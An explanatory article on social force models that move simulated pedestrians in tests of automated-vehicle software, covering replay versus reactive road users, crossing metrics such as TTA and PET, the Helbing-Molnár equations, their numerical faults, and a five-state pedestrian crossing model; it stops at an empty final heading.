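# Social force models of pedestrians and drivers in simulated tests of automated vehicles

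## Why simulated tests need people who react

A social force model computes how a simulated person walks as if forces were acting on them. One force draws them towards their destination at their preferred speed, and others push them away from walls, other people and vehicles. The sum of the forces is an acceleration, which determines the person's next step. Researchers devised these models in the 1990s to study crowds. Developers of automated vehicles (AVs) now use them to move the pedestrians, and sometimes the cyclists and other drivers, in simulations that test the software that drives the AVs.

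Developers test automated vehicles (AVs) in simulation because looking for rare events on public roads is slow, expensive and dangerous. In a simulation, an engineer can run the same near miss a hundred times and shift the timing by a tenth of a second each time. But Markkula, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Models of Human Decision-Making as Tools for Estimating and Optimizing Impacts*, called the models of human behaviour the least mature component of virtual testing. They argued that recordings of real traffic are enough for some purposes, but that a test needs a simulated person if it depends on how a person and an AV respond to each other.

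### The parts of a simulated test

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, University of Leeds, 2026) describes a test small enough for every part to be seen.

The first part is the software under test. The Leeds team tried two versions: Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, and the much simpler rule-based controller that comes with the driving simulator CARLA. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages of a complete system: perception turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, decision-making picks an action such as slowing down, and path-planning turns that action into a trajectory the vehicle can follow. A test can cover all of these stages or only the later ones. Autoware had to detect the pedestrian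 through simulated sensors. The widely used nuPlan benchmark skips perception and gives the planning software the movements of everyone nearby, so a good score there is no evidence that the vehicle would have detected the pedestrian.

The virtual road was a straight street in one of CARLA's ready-made towns, with a zebra crossing and no traffic lights. The AV approached at 30 km/h. The only other road user was a pedestrian, who stood 2 m back from the kerb and appeared when the AV was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The researchers ran each timing 20 times with CARLA's built-in pedestrian and 20 times with COMMOTIONS, a model of human perception, decision-making and movement.

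The team recorded any collisions, who went first and by what time margin, and whether the car ever braked harder than 2.5 m/s².

A simulated road user has to show what a particular pedestrian would have done if, for example, the car had braked half a second sooner. Engineers can check the virtual road against a survey and the simulated camera against a real one, but they have no record of what the pedestrian would have done in that case.

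### Replay, script or reaction

Simulated people can move according to a recording, a script, or a model that responds to what happens around them.

Replay is the simplest method. The simulator plays back the recorded positions of real road users, while the AV takes the place of the car that made the recording. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that no method comes closer to real behaviour as long as the AV does exactly what the original car did. If the AV does anything else, the replayed road users don't react to it.

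Suppose a recording begins with a car 25 m from a crossing, travelling at 30 km/h. The driver holds that speed, reaches the crossing after 3.0 seconds and brakes later, for a junction. A pedestrian at the kerb lets the car pass and steps into the lane behind it, 4.0 seconds into the recording. In the simulated test, an AV replaces the car. It slows by 1 m/s every second from the start, so at 4.0 seconds its front bumper has just reached the crossing and it is still moving at about 16 km/h. The replayed pedestrian steps out anyway and walks into it. A real pedestrian would have seen the car in the way and waited, or would have noticed it slowing and perhaps crossed earlier. The simulator records a collision, and the AV fails the test because it braked earlier than the driver did.

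The same thing happens with recorded cars, and researchers have counted the cases. *SimNet* (2021) described a planner that drove slightly slower than the original car and was hit from behind by a replayed follower. Those collisions disappeared once the follower could react. The planner had also learned to wait for the car behind to creep forward before setting off, a fault that replay could hide because the recorded car always moved on schedule.

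Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four driving systems through 656 pairs of episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that reacts. Collisions that were not the AV's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Almost all of those 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the AV. Collisions that were the AV's fault rose from 113 to 139, but that difference could be due to chance. In this experiment, replay gave a misleading picture of why the systems crashed, but they ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic. The team says it has not tested whether the reactive traffic matches real driving.

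Zhang and colleagues found that replay led to a collision with the AV in 83.46% of 2,636 scenarios. They had picked those scenarios because the AV's departure from the recording created a conflict, so the figure does not apply to ordinary driving.

An engineer can script a simulated pedestrian by specifying a path and a trigger, such as "start walking when the car is 20 m away". Scripts are repeatable and easy to explain, but a scripted pedestrian responds only to its trigger. The one that Li and colleagues tried started walking even when the car was on a parallel road, and it never started sooner when the car gave way.

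A reactive model recalculates a person's next movement at every time step from the current positions and speeds of those nearby. Social force models are reactive, and so is CARLA's own pedestrian, which heads for a destination and avoids whatever comes close but doesn't decide when to cross. Models therefore differ in how much they react, and they can also react badly. In the *AETHER* comparison, the social-force pedestrians collided with the car in 10 to 23% of the trials that varied its behaviour.

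Tests often mix the three. The Leeds team scripted the moment at which the pedestrian appeared and let the model determine the rest. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a model to control the vehicles that matter most to the AV, judged by distance, relative speed and heading, and replayed all the others.

### Interaction, closed loop and the three time measures

Replay lacks interaction. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) define an interaction as a situation in which the behaviour of at least two road users can be interpreted as influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Older road-safety research tended to require an actual collision course, but this definition also includes a pedestrian who sees a car coming and waits, which is most of what happens at crossings. The replayed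 pedestrian in the example does not meet the definition, because they were responding to a different car when they were recorded.

A closed-loop simulation is one in which the AV and the simulated road users keep reacting to each other. At each time step, the AV's software takes the map and everything that has happened so far and computes the AV's next state. The model of the other road users takes the same information and computes theirs. The simulator applies both results, moves the clock forward and starts again, ten times a second in *nuPlan-R*. Written out, with *p* for the AV's software and *q* for the model of everyone else:

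AV at *t*+1 = *p*(map, history up to *t*)

others at *t*+1 = *q*(map, history up to *t*)

Under replay, *q* does not depend on the history and simply returns the next recorded position. Usage of the term "closed-loop" varies. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan paper, counts a simulation as closed-loop when the AV's own actions affect where it goes, even if everyone else is on replay. Readers who see a claim of "closed-loop testing" should check whether the other road users also react or are only replayed.

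Time to arrival (TTA) is the time an approaching vehicle needs to reach the crossing point at its current speed, calculated as distance divided by speed. A car 25 m away travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) has a TTA of 25 / 8.33 = 3.0 s. The calculation assumes constant speed, so a braking car takes longer to arrive than its TTA; the careful AV in the example took 3.9 s. The same TTA can also look different to a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car with a TTA of 3.0 s is about 42 m away, and Crosato and colleagues report that more people cross in front of the faster car when TTAs are equal, because they rely more on distance than on time.

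Gap acceptance is the decision to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. Researchers usually plot the share of people who cross at each TTA, and the share rises as the TTA grows. With the COMMOTIONS pedestrian in the Leeds test, the share rose from about 10% at 6 s to nearly 100% at 18 s. These times look long partly because the pedestrian started 2 m short of the kerb. The share also depends on the counting rule. The Leeds team counted a gap as accepted if the pedestrian got across before the car reached the point where their paths met. A study that counts the first step onto the road could report a different figure for the same behaviour.

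Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it. If the pedestrian accepts the 3.0 s gap and is clear of the car's path after 2.0 s, and the car keeps its speed, the PET is 1.0 s. Wang and colleagues treated anything under 1.5 s as unsafe. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) estimated PET on a test track by dividing the car's distance from the conflict point when the pedestrian got clear by its speed at that moment. Here that is 8.33 m divided by 8.33 m/s, which is also 1.0 s. The two methods give different results if the car changes speed afterwards.

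PET cannot be measured if a pedestrian stops at the kerb and never crosses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that it also cannot serve as a warning during an encounter, because it exists only after both road users have used the conflict area. A very high PET does not prove good driving, because the AV may have braked far too early. The Leeds team therefore tuned their controller to meet a minimum PET rather than to maximise it.

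### Where the forces come from

The idea of a social force is older than pedestrian simulation. In *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951), the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that social fields, or social forces, guide changes in a person's behaviour. Researchers who modelled pedestrians in the 1970s and 1980s mostly compared crowds with gases and fluids. Dirk Helbing, a physicist, developed the first version of a force model for individual walkers in 1990 and 1991, and in 1995 he and Molnár turned it into an equation of motion in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. The force represents the walker's motivation to act, not a physical push, and the walker produces the acceleration. Helbing and Molnár thought an equation could capture this because walkers meet the same situations every day and respond more or less automatically. For new or complicated situations, they recommended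 models of decision-making instead. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (2021) makes a similar distinction, using forces for simple reactions and game theory for negotiation. It is not obvious whether stepping out in front of a car is a simple reaction or a negotiation.

Test engineers like the model because it is quick to compute and easy to understand and adjust. Each simulated person requires only a few sums per time step. Each term has a meaning that an engineer can explain to a colleague, and the parameters are quantities such as a person's preferred walking speed (1.34 m/s on average in the 1995 simulations) or the relaxation time, the time constant with which they return to that speed after a disturbance (0.5 s). A shorter relaxation time makes walkers more aggressive, so an engineer who wants that behavior can start by changing one number. COMMOTIONS,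 by comparison, needs considerable computing power once a search runs through many individuals and timings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that social force models are efficient but say that they oversimplify, leaving out much of the variability of real people.

The alternatives fall into four rough families. Rule-based models follow fixed instructions, such as crossing whenever the gap exceeds a threshold, and many authors count social force models among them. Cognitive models represent perception and decision. In the 2018 paper by Markkula and colleagues, a pedestrian accumulates noisy evidence about whether there is time to cross until the evidence reaches a threshold. Game-theoretic models assign each road user a payoff for going first, waiting and colliding, and compute what a rational player would do given the other's options. Learned models get their behaviour from recordings or from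 practice in a simulator. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian by rewarding safe and quick crossings while limiting what it could see and how fast it could respond.

The choice of reactive model can change a vehicle's test result. In the Leeds test, the vehicle software stayed the same while the pedestrian model changed. CARLA's pedestrian produced several collisions, most often when it appeared 10 to 14 seconds ahead of the car, and COMMOTIONS produced none. Peng and colleagues, who simulated surrounding cars, found that changing the model could also reverse the ranking of two planners. On their harder set of scenarios, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed beat a learned one, PlanTF, by 75 points to 60 when the surrounding cars followed a simple car-following rule. When a learned model drove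 those cars, PlanTF won by 73 to 67. The ranking did not change in *AETHER*, but that experiment compared replay with one reactive model, rather than comparing two reactive models. Anyone running or judging such a test therefore needs to know whether the AV would have got the same result with a different model of the people around it.

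## Writing the equation of motion for one pedestrian

Helbing and Molnár wrote a pedestrian's acceleration as the sum of five terms:

acceleration = goal force + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attraction + random fluctuations

The model leaves out pedestrians' mass, so every force is expressed as an acceleration in m/s². A reader with a pocket calculator can work out the combined effect of the forces when one pedestrian meets one obstacle, which is the situation that matters at a crossing.

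### The terms of the 1995 model

The goal force pulls the walker towards the desired speed and direction. Let *v*₀ be the desired speed, **e** an arrow of length 1 that points to the next corner of the route, **v** the current velocity and τ the relaxation time. Then

goal force = (*v*₀**e** − **v**) / τ

With the average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a relaxation time of 0.5 s, a person who sets off from the kerb initially accelerates at 2.68 m/s², reaches 0.85 m/s after half a second and has covered 0.76 m after one second. This initial acceleration is higher than in normal walking, where Lakoba, Kaup and Finkelstein, in *Modifications of the Helbing-Molnár-Farkas-Vicsek Social Force Model for Pedestrian Evolution* (2005), point to data suggesting a maximum of 0.2 g, or about 2 m/s². The same term also brakes the walker. If the desired speed drops to zero, an average pedestrian moves another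 0.67 m before stopping.

The repulsion from another person is the slope of an imaginary hill with its peak at that person. The height of the hill is

*V* = 2.1 · exp(−*b* / 0.3)

with *V* in m²/s² and *b* in metres. Around someone who stands still the hill is round, and *b* is the distance between the two people. The slope is then 7 · exp(−*b* / 0.3) m/s², because 2.1 divided by 0.3 is 7. Around someone who is walking, the contour lines are ellipses that stretch forward, because a walking person needs space for the next step and others leave it free. In that case *b* is half the short width of the ellipse on which the walker stands:

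2*b* = √((*d*₁ + *d*₂)² − *s*²)

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the other person, *d*₂ is the distance to the place the other person will reach in 2 seconds, and *s* is how far the other person walks in that time. Helbing and Molnár describe *s* as about one step, but at 1.34 m/s it comes to 2.68 m.

The ellipse greatly increases the repulsion from someone approaching. When a person walking towards a pedestrian is 3 m away, *b* is 0.98 m and the repulsion is 0.45 m/s². If that person were standing still at the same distance, the repulsion would be 0.0003 m/s². The formula leaves out the pedestrian's own velocity, so walking towards a standing person produces no more repulsion than waiting at the same distance from them.

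Walls repel pedestrians in the same way, but with a steeper potential. The resulting acceleration is 50 · exp(−*d* / 0.2) m/s², where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest point of the wall. This gives 0.34 m/s² at 1 m and 4.1 m/s² at 0.5 m. Helbing and Molnár treat street edges as walls. An engineer who does the same needs a rule that removes the kerb's repulsion when a pedestrian decides to cross.

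Attraction draws walkers to friends, street performers or shop windows, and it fades with time as their interest declines. The paper gives no formula for the fading.

The model halves the force from anything outside the pedestrian's 200-degree field of view. A person half a metre in front of the pedestrian produces a backward acceleration of 1.32 m/s², while the same person half a metre behind produces a forward acceleration of 0.66 m/s².

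The random fluctuations represent choices between equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and departures from habit. The model caps a pedestrian's speed at 1.3 times the desired speed, or 1.74 m/s for the average person. A pedestrian who is meant to run into the road needs a higher desired speed or a different cap.

| Parameter | Value in the 1995 simulations |
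|---|---|
| Desired speed | mean 1.34 m/s, standard deviation 0.26 m/s |
| Speed cap | 1.3 times the desired speed |
| Relaxation time | 0.5 s |
| Repulsion from people | strength 2.1 m²/s², range 0.3 m |
| Look-ahead time in the ellipse | 2 s |
| Repulsion from walls | strength 10 m²/s², range 0.2 m |
| Field of view | 200 degrees |
| Weight outside the field of view | 0.5 |

Helbing and Molnár left attraction and fluctuations out of their published simulations, so their results come from the goal force, the two kinds of repulsion, the field of view and the speed cap.

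### Walking straight at a standing person

Suppose an average pedestrian walks straight at someone who is standing still. With 1 m between their centres, the repulsion is only 0.25 m/s². At half a metre it is 1.32 m/s². Meanwhile the goal force grows as the walker slows down, and it reaches 2.68 m/s² when the walker stops. The walker can stay at rest only where the two forces balance:

7 · exp(−*r* / 0.3) = 2.68, so *r* = 0.3 · ln(7 / 2.68) = 0.29 m

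A distance of 0.29 m between two pedestrians' centres is too close. *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model* (Kretz, 2015) represents each body as a circle with a radius of 0.26 m, so at that distance the two bodies overlap by about 0.23 m. In a numerical solution of the equation, the walker comes even closer during the approach, to within about 0.11 m of the other person's centre, before the repulsion pushes them back.

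Helbing and Molnár knew that a potential with a hard core would be more realistic, but they expected it to give the same results because their simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance. In a crowd on a wide walkway, a walker whose path is slightly off-center from another person gets pushed sideways and slips past. But a pedestrian in a vehicle test may well walk straight at a waiting person or a parked car.

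### Adding bodies and contact

In 2000, Helbing and two co-authors published an extended version for crowds escaping from a room. It gives each walker a mass and a radius, and the repulsion depends on the gap between the bodies instead of the distance between their centres. The equations are still in use: López, Mazzone and colleagues (2025), in *An evacuation simulator for pedestrian dynamics based on the Social Force Model*, built them into an open-source program with the usual parameters. Written as forces in newtons, they are:

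social repulsion = 2,000 · exp(−gap / 0.08)

body force = 120,000 · overlap

sliding friction = 240,000 · overlap · difference in sideways speed

The gap and the overlap are in metres, and the last two forces act only when bodies touch. At the moment of contact, the social repulsion accelerates an 80 kg person at 25 m/s². The average walker from the example now stops with 18 cm between the two bodies.

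The contact forces also produce the "faster is slower" effect that the extension became known for. When people push harder towards an exit, they jam against each other and the room empties more slowly.

These parameters suit a crowd at a door better than a person on a pavement. Lakoba and colleagues calculated that an 80 kg pedestrian walking at a wall at 1.5 m/s would hardly slow until the last moment and then brake at almost 1.4 g, because the repulsion has such a short range. At a gap of 50 cm, the force between two people is less than 5 N, which is too weak to explain why people in a loose crowd keep about that distance. If two bodies overlap by 5 cm, the contact force is 6,000 N, more than seven times the pedestrian's weight.

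The team lengthened the range of the repulsion from 0.08 m to 0.5 m, which reduced the braking to less than 0.3 g. But a newcomer approaching an exit where a few people were already waiting would then turn round and run away. To prevent this, the team had to make the repulsion depend on the density of the crowd and on whether people were face to face or one behind the other. They also gave the pedestrians a memory for exits and obstacles. Parameters that make a crowd realistic can therefore make an individual unrealistic, and vice versa. A test engineer who copies the values from 2000 gets pedestrians tuned for evacuation.

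### Lanes and doors are weak evidence

Helbing and Molnár supported their model by showing that it reproduces two patterns seen in real crowds, although the equation has no terms for forming lanes or taking turns. On a simulated walkway 10 m wide and 50 m long, people entered from both ends and sorted themselves into about four lanes, each moving in one direction. Wider walkways produced more lanes. At a narrow door between two groups, one group passed through until pressure from the other side stopped the flow and the direction switched.

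However, very different rules produce the same patterns. Cristín, Méndez and Campos (2019), in *General scaling in bidirectional flows of self-avoiding agents*, simulated two-way flows with three avoidance rules: repulsion that depended on distance, repulsion that depended on the time left before a collision, and repeatedly choosing the direction with the longest free path. Lanes formed with all three. Lakoba and colleagues mention a model in which people hop between squares on a grid, and its developers also reported lanes and alternating flow at a door.

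A lane results from hundreds of encounters, so it can form even if each walker gives way half a second too late, but the same delay at a crossing can cause a collision.

Force-based models do worse in tests against individual walkers. Jain, Prawesh and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Pedestrian Dynamics Models for Common Scenarios*, filmed volunteers in four simple situations, such as walking past a single obstacle, and ran five force-based models through the same situations. Models that completed at least 80% of their trajectories successfully received a score for overlap, oscillation, smoothness of path, changes of speed and travel time. The best model scored 57.14%. In a social force model based on distance alone, pedestrians oscillated on every path past a single obstacle and walked through obstacles when there were many. In an elliptical version, the forces from many obstacles added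 up until the pedestrian stopped before reaching the first one.

### What the repulsion should depend on

Kretz explains that the three best-known versions of the model differ mainly in which velocity, if any, they use to calculate the force between two people. The 1995 version uses the velocity of the person exerting the force, the 2000 version uses no velocity, and a 2007 version uses the relative velocity of the two people. In the 2007 version, two people approaching each other therefore repel more strongly than two people walking side by side. Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025) report in *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* that many current extensions include relative velocity, and they warn that small changes in the parameters of force-based models can lead to very different outcomes.

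In *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014) tried to infer the force from recordings of real people. They had 1,146 trajectories from streets and campuses and 354 from laboratory experiments in which a dense crowd walked through a bottleneck. They wanted to know which quantity best predicts how strongly two people avoid each other.

For each candidate variable, such as distance, they measured how often pairs of people occurred at each value. They then divided this frequency by the frequency expected if people ignored each other. To estimate the expected frequency, they shuffled the times in the recordings, which paired up people who had not been there together. A ratio far below 1 means that people avoid that value.

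Distance was a poor predictor because, at the same distance, the ratio depended on how quickly the two people were approaching each other. People are often close together when heading the same way but rarely get that close when on a collision course. The results for slow, medium and fast approaches fell on the same curve when plotted against time to collision, which is the time until two people would touch if both kept their current velocities.

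The team converted the ratio into an "interaction energy", using a formula from statistical physics in which rare situations have high energy. In both sets of recordings, the energy fell with the square of the time to collision. The fitted exponents were 2.05 outdoors and 2.02 in the bottleneck. Outdoors, there was no detectable interaction beyond 2.4 seconds, and the team estimated that people would react up to about 3 seconds ahead if nobody else were in between. With *T* for the time to collision in seconds, the law is

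*E* = (*k* / *T*²) · exp(−*T* / 3)

The force is the slope of this energy as the walker's position changes. In their simulations, Karamouzas and colleagues set *k* to 1.5.

This force acts much earlier than the one from 1995. When the pedestrian walking towards a standing person is 2 m away, measured between their centres, and each has a radius of 0.25 m, the time to collision is 1.1 seconds. The repulsion is then 1.3 m/s², compared with 0.009 m/s² in the 1995 model. The force is zero between two people who are not on a collision course. A pedestrian standing at the kerb is not on a collision course with a passing car, so this force alone would not keep them there while the car drives past.

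Karamouzas and colleagues reported that simulations with the 2000 force, which depends on distance, did not reproduce the law. But Cristín and colleagues found that in disordered two-way crowds, all three of their avoidance rules, including a repulsion that depended only on distance, produced an exponent of about 2. Once lanes had formed, the exponent was about 1 for all three. They concluded that the exponent does not reveal which rule pedestrians use. Their distance-based force weakened as a power of distance instead of exponentially, which may explain part of the disagreement with Karamouzas and colleagues.

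The objection is serious for anyone who would choose a pedestrian model because it reproduces the power law. But it does not show that people react to distance, and the recordings contain direct examples of anticipation. In one, two people heading straight for each other swerve while they are still far apart. In another, two people walk close together without any relative acceleration. Forces that include velocity can represent both cases, unlike a force based on distance alone. None of these recordings was about people reacting to cars.

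### Running the model step by step

A computer cannot solve the equation continuously, so it moves everyone forward in small time steps. In each step, the program does the following:

1. For each pedestrian, find the next corner of the route and compute the goal force.
2. Add the repulsion from every person and wall nearby, halving whatever lies outside the field of view.
3. Add attraction and a random fluctuation, if the model uses them.
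4. Multiply the total by the length of the time step and add the result to the velocity. Apply the speed cap.
5. Move each pedestrian by the new velocity times the length of the time step.
6. Remove pedestrians who have arrived, advance the clock and start again.

The program should compute everyone's forces from the same set of positions before it moves anyone. Otherwise the result depends on the order in which it updates them.

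This scheme is a form of Euler's method. *Microscopic Pedestrian Flow Characteristics* (2016) uses Euler's method because the more accurate Runge-Kutta method slowed the program considerably with more than 100 pedestrians. A vehicle test with a handful of pedestrians is small enough to use Runge-Kutta. For a related pedestrian model, *Multi-scale description of pedestrian collective dynamics with port-Hamiltonian systems* (2022) found that the leapfrog method, which updates positions and velocities alternately, was more accurate than Euler's method at every step length tried, but slower than the explicit forms of Euler's method.

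### Four faults and their cures

If the time step is too long, a simulated pedestrian can land deep inside another body and then shoot backwards. Driving simulators often update ten times a second. In a tenth of a second, an average pedestrian walks 13 cm, and over that distance the social repulsion of the 2000 version grows more than fivefold. Running several short pedestrian steps within each step of the driving simulator solves the problem. *Basics of Modelling the Pedestrian Flow* reports that a step of 0.001 s was sufficient for its model. In the single-obstacle tests by Jain and colleagues, the paths stopped changing once the step was down to 0.01 s. Lakoba and colleagues had the program shorten the step whenever people were close together or approaching fast, and they set the rule so that shortening it further changed the time a crowd took to leave a room by no more than 5%. Repeating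 a test with half the step length is an easy way to check that the step is short enough.

Oscillation is harder to get rid of, because it can come from the equation itself. The pedestrian walks up to someone, goes too far, backs off and comes forward again. At a kerb, an AV could mistake this for a person starting to cross, and brake. Kretz showed that near the stopping point the model behaves like a weight on a spring. For the 1995 and 2000 versions, the movement dies out without swinging only if

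4 · desired speed · relaxation time ≤ range of the repulsion

With the 1995 parameters, the left side of the condition is 2.68 m and the right side is 0.3 m, so the walker oscillates, reversing direction about every 1.1 seconds. The condition is twice as strict if two people walk towards each other. A longer range stops the oscillation but keeps people unrealistically far apart. In one series of Kretz's simulations, the oscillation disappeared at a range of 9 m, and the walker stopped 6.75 m from the other person.

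Chraibi (2014), in *Oscillating behavior within the social force model*, also found that realistic parameters lead to oscillation when the force depends on distance alone, and he concluded that the model needs velocity terms. Kretz likewise recommends the 2007 version, either alone or added to an older one, because relative velocity damps the oscillation. *Simulation of Crowd Egress with Environmental Stressors* (2022) argues that oscillation seldom appears even without such a term, because people in two dimensions can step aside. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, however, walkers had room to step aside and still oscillated.

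A second kind of oscillation appears when a program sends a pedestrian to an exact point. The goal force always drives the pedestrian toward the point at full desired speed, so the pedestrian overshoots, turns round and overshoots again. With typical values, the swings shrink below 1 cm after about seven passes and 2.1 seconds. The pedestrian should have an area or a line as a destination, or slow down before reaching the point.

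Overlap means people walk into or through each other, or through a parked car. It happens when the repulsion at contact is weaker than the goal force of someone standing still. To prevent overlap, the strength of the repulsion times the relaxation time, in Kretz's notation, has to exceed the desired speed. Body radii and contact forces help, but very stiff bodies require very short time steps.

Lakoba and colleagues used softer bodies and corrected the positions after each step. Their program finds the pedestrian with the largest overlap, moves that person clear of any wall, holds them in place and moves the neighbours away. It repeats this until nobody overlaps. Another option is to replace forces with a model that chooses velocity directly, which allows strict control over overlap, as *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (2024) points out.

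Deadlock occurs when the forces cancel out. If two people walk exactly towards each other and the repulsion depends only on distance, each pushes the other straight back and neither moves sideways, so they stop face to face. In a vehicle test, a pedestrian may then stand in the road until the test times out, and the AV gets a poor score for waiting. *Deep Social Force* (2021) found that a repulsive potential with a sharp tip in front of the walker prevents this. An asymmetric potential also makes pedestrians prefer to pass on one side, as people do in many countries. The random fluctuations in the 1995 model can also break the symmetry, which is a good reason to switch them on.

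Programming errors can look like these faults, so an engineer should test the code on a case with a known answer. Kretz did this with the commercial program PTV Viswalk. He sent one pedestrian straight towards a stationary one and compared the stopping distance with the formula's prediction. Over 22 parameter combinations, the two differed by no more than 3 mm. For the 1995 model, with the parameters in the table and fluctuations switched off, the walker should stop 0.29 m from the other person's centre.

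## Adding cars and the decision to cross

A car is several metres long, moves faster than anyone walks, and may or may not give way. The simplest way to model one is to add another repulsive force to the pedestrian's equation. That can be enough in a car park, but on a street the force acts far too late, so the pedestrian also needs a rule for deciding when to step off the kerb.

*A Multi-State Social Force Based Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Yang, Redmill and Özgüner, 2020) combines a social force from the car on the pedestrian with a rule for deciding whether to cross. The model has one pedestrian, one car and a two-lane road without a zebra crossing or traffic lights, and a reader can check most of it by hand.

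### The push from a car

Distance to the centre of a car means little to a pedestrian. Someone beside the rear wheel may be 2 m from the centre and half a metre from the bodywork. The program therefore finds the point on the car's outline that is nearest to the pedestrian. It measures from there to the pedestrian's centre, then subtracts the pedestrian's radius (0.27 m) and a small buffer. The result is the clearance, *d*. The force points from the car's nearest point to the pedestrian and fades exponentially:

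force = 200 · exp(−2.6*d*)

Dividing by the pedestrian's mass of 80 kg gives an acceleration:

push = 2.5 · exp(−2.6*d*) m/s²

The push is 2.5 m/s² at zero clearance, 0.68 m/s² at 0.5 m, 0.19 m/s² at 1 m and 0.01 m/s² at 2 m.

The formula does not include the car's speed, so a parked car and a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) push equally hard from the same distance. But the moving car covers the last metre in 0.1 s. If it does not brake for a pedestrian standing in its path, the push will have moved them 4 mm and given them a speed of 0.1 m/s by the time the car reaches them.

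The force also pushes pedestrians the wrong way. For someone in the middle of the lane, the car's nearest point is on its front bumper, so the force pushes them straight down the road ahead of the car instead of towards the kerb.

The car's push is too weak to keep a pedestrian out of even a parked car. In this model the goal force has a relaxation time of 0.27 s, so a stationary pedestrian whose desired speed is 1.4 m/s is pulled toward the goal at 5.25 m/s². The car's push balances this pull only at a clearance of −0.29 m. If the buffer is 0.22 m, as in a related model from the same laboratory, the pedestrian comes to rest with 7 cm of their body inside the car.

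### A longer reach for faster cars

The Ohio State University laboratory where this model originated had already published a model with forces that grow with the car's speed. *Social Force Based Microscopic Modeling of Vehicle-Crowd Interaction* (Yang, Özgüner and Redmill, 2018) gives each car a look-ahead distance of 12 m plus 1 m for every m/s of speed, so a car at 3 m/s affects people up to 15 m ahead of its centre. The force in this area pushes people mostly sideways, out of the car's way. The team set the parameters by watching simulations and adjusting whatever looked wrong.

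A later version measures clearance from a virtual outline around the car. *A Social Force Based Pedestrian Motion Model Considering Multi-Pedestrian Interaction* (Yang, Özgüner and Redmill, 2020) extends the car's real outline by 0.22 m on all sides, and in front by another 0.51 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.39 s. At 3 m/s, the virtual outline reaches 4.9 m ahead of the bumper. A pedestrian walking towards the car feels a push of 9.7 m/s² on reaching this outline, though the model caps acceleration at 5 m/s². Someone walking directly away from the car feels about a third of that push. As the push grows, the goal force fades, so a pedestrian in danger stops trying to reach the destination.

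This crowd model is for groups of at least five people and cars slower than 4 m/s, and the team fitted it to recordings from a car park. At 10 m/s the virtual outline would reach almost 15 m ahead, but the recordings don't show how people react to a car at that speed.

The multi-state article refers readers to the crowd model for details of the vehicle force, but the formula printed in the multi-state article has no speed term. If an engineer rebuilds the multi-state model from its printed equations, the car's force will have the same range at every speed.

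Real pedestrians can stand still at the kerb until they decide to cross, but giving the car's repulsive force a longer reach would not reproduce this. The goal force acts the whole time on a simulated pedestrian whose destination is across the road. To hold them at the kerb, the push from the car would have to cancel the goal force exactly, even as the car approached and the push grew. If the push is too weak, the pedestrian creeps into the road, and if it is too strong, they back away across the pavement.

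### Five states

The cure is to let a decision control the destination. While the pedestrian waits, the destination is a spot beside the road, so the goal force keeps them there. Once they decide to cross, the program moves the destination to the other side. Yang and colleagues organised this as a state machine, a set of named phases with rules for moving between them:

1. **Initialising.** The program draws a desired speed, with a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and a gap threshold with a mean of 2.5 s. It sets the destination to a waiting area centred half a metre from the road.
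2. **Approaching.** The pedestrian walks to the waiting area. Only the goal force acts.
3. **Waiting.** The program updates the car's TTA at every time step. When the TTA exceeds the pedestrian's threshold, the destination moves to the far side of the road. Until then the pedestrian stays put.
4. **Crossing.** The goal force and the push from the car both act while the pedestrian is in the car's lane. The pedestrian speeds up if the car would otherwise arrive first.
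5. **Finishing.** Once the pedestrian has left the lane, the push from the car stops and they walk on to the destination.

With these parameters, the pedestrian also overshoots the waiting spot by only about 1% of the distance, because the desired speed falls as the destination gets closer. It drops to 71% of its normal value at 1 m and 45% at 0.5 m.

The waiting rule makes the pedestrian react to the way the car drives. In one published run, the car started 16.5 m away at 10 m/s, which is a TTA of 1.65 s, and the pedestrian had a threshold of 4.27 s. The car braked because its software assumed that the pedestrian would keep walking into the road, although the pedestrian was slowing down to wait. As the car slowed, its TTA rose and passed the threshold after about 2.2 s. The pedestrian then crossed while the car stood still.

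The TTA formula divides by zero when the car stops, and the distance becomes negative after the car has passed. Code for this rule should make the pedestrian treat the gap as large enough in both cases.

In the crossing state, the program compares the car's TTA with the time the pedestrian needs to clear the lane. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s with 2 m left needs 1.4 s. If the car is only 1.0 s away, the program raises the pedestrian's desired speed to 2.0 m/s. A pedestrian with 3 m left and the same 1.0 s would need 3 m/s, but the maximum is 2.5 m/s, so they cannot clear the lane in time. The rules don't allow a crossing pedestrian to return to waiting, so this pedestrian keeps going and the car has to brake.

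### What 18,000 runs showed

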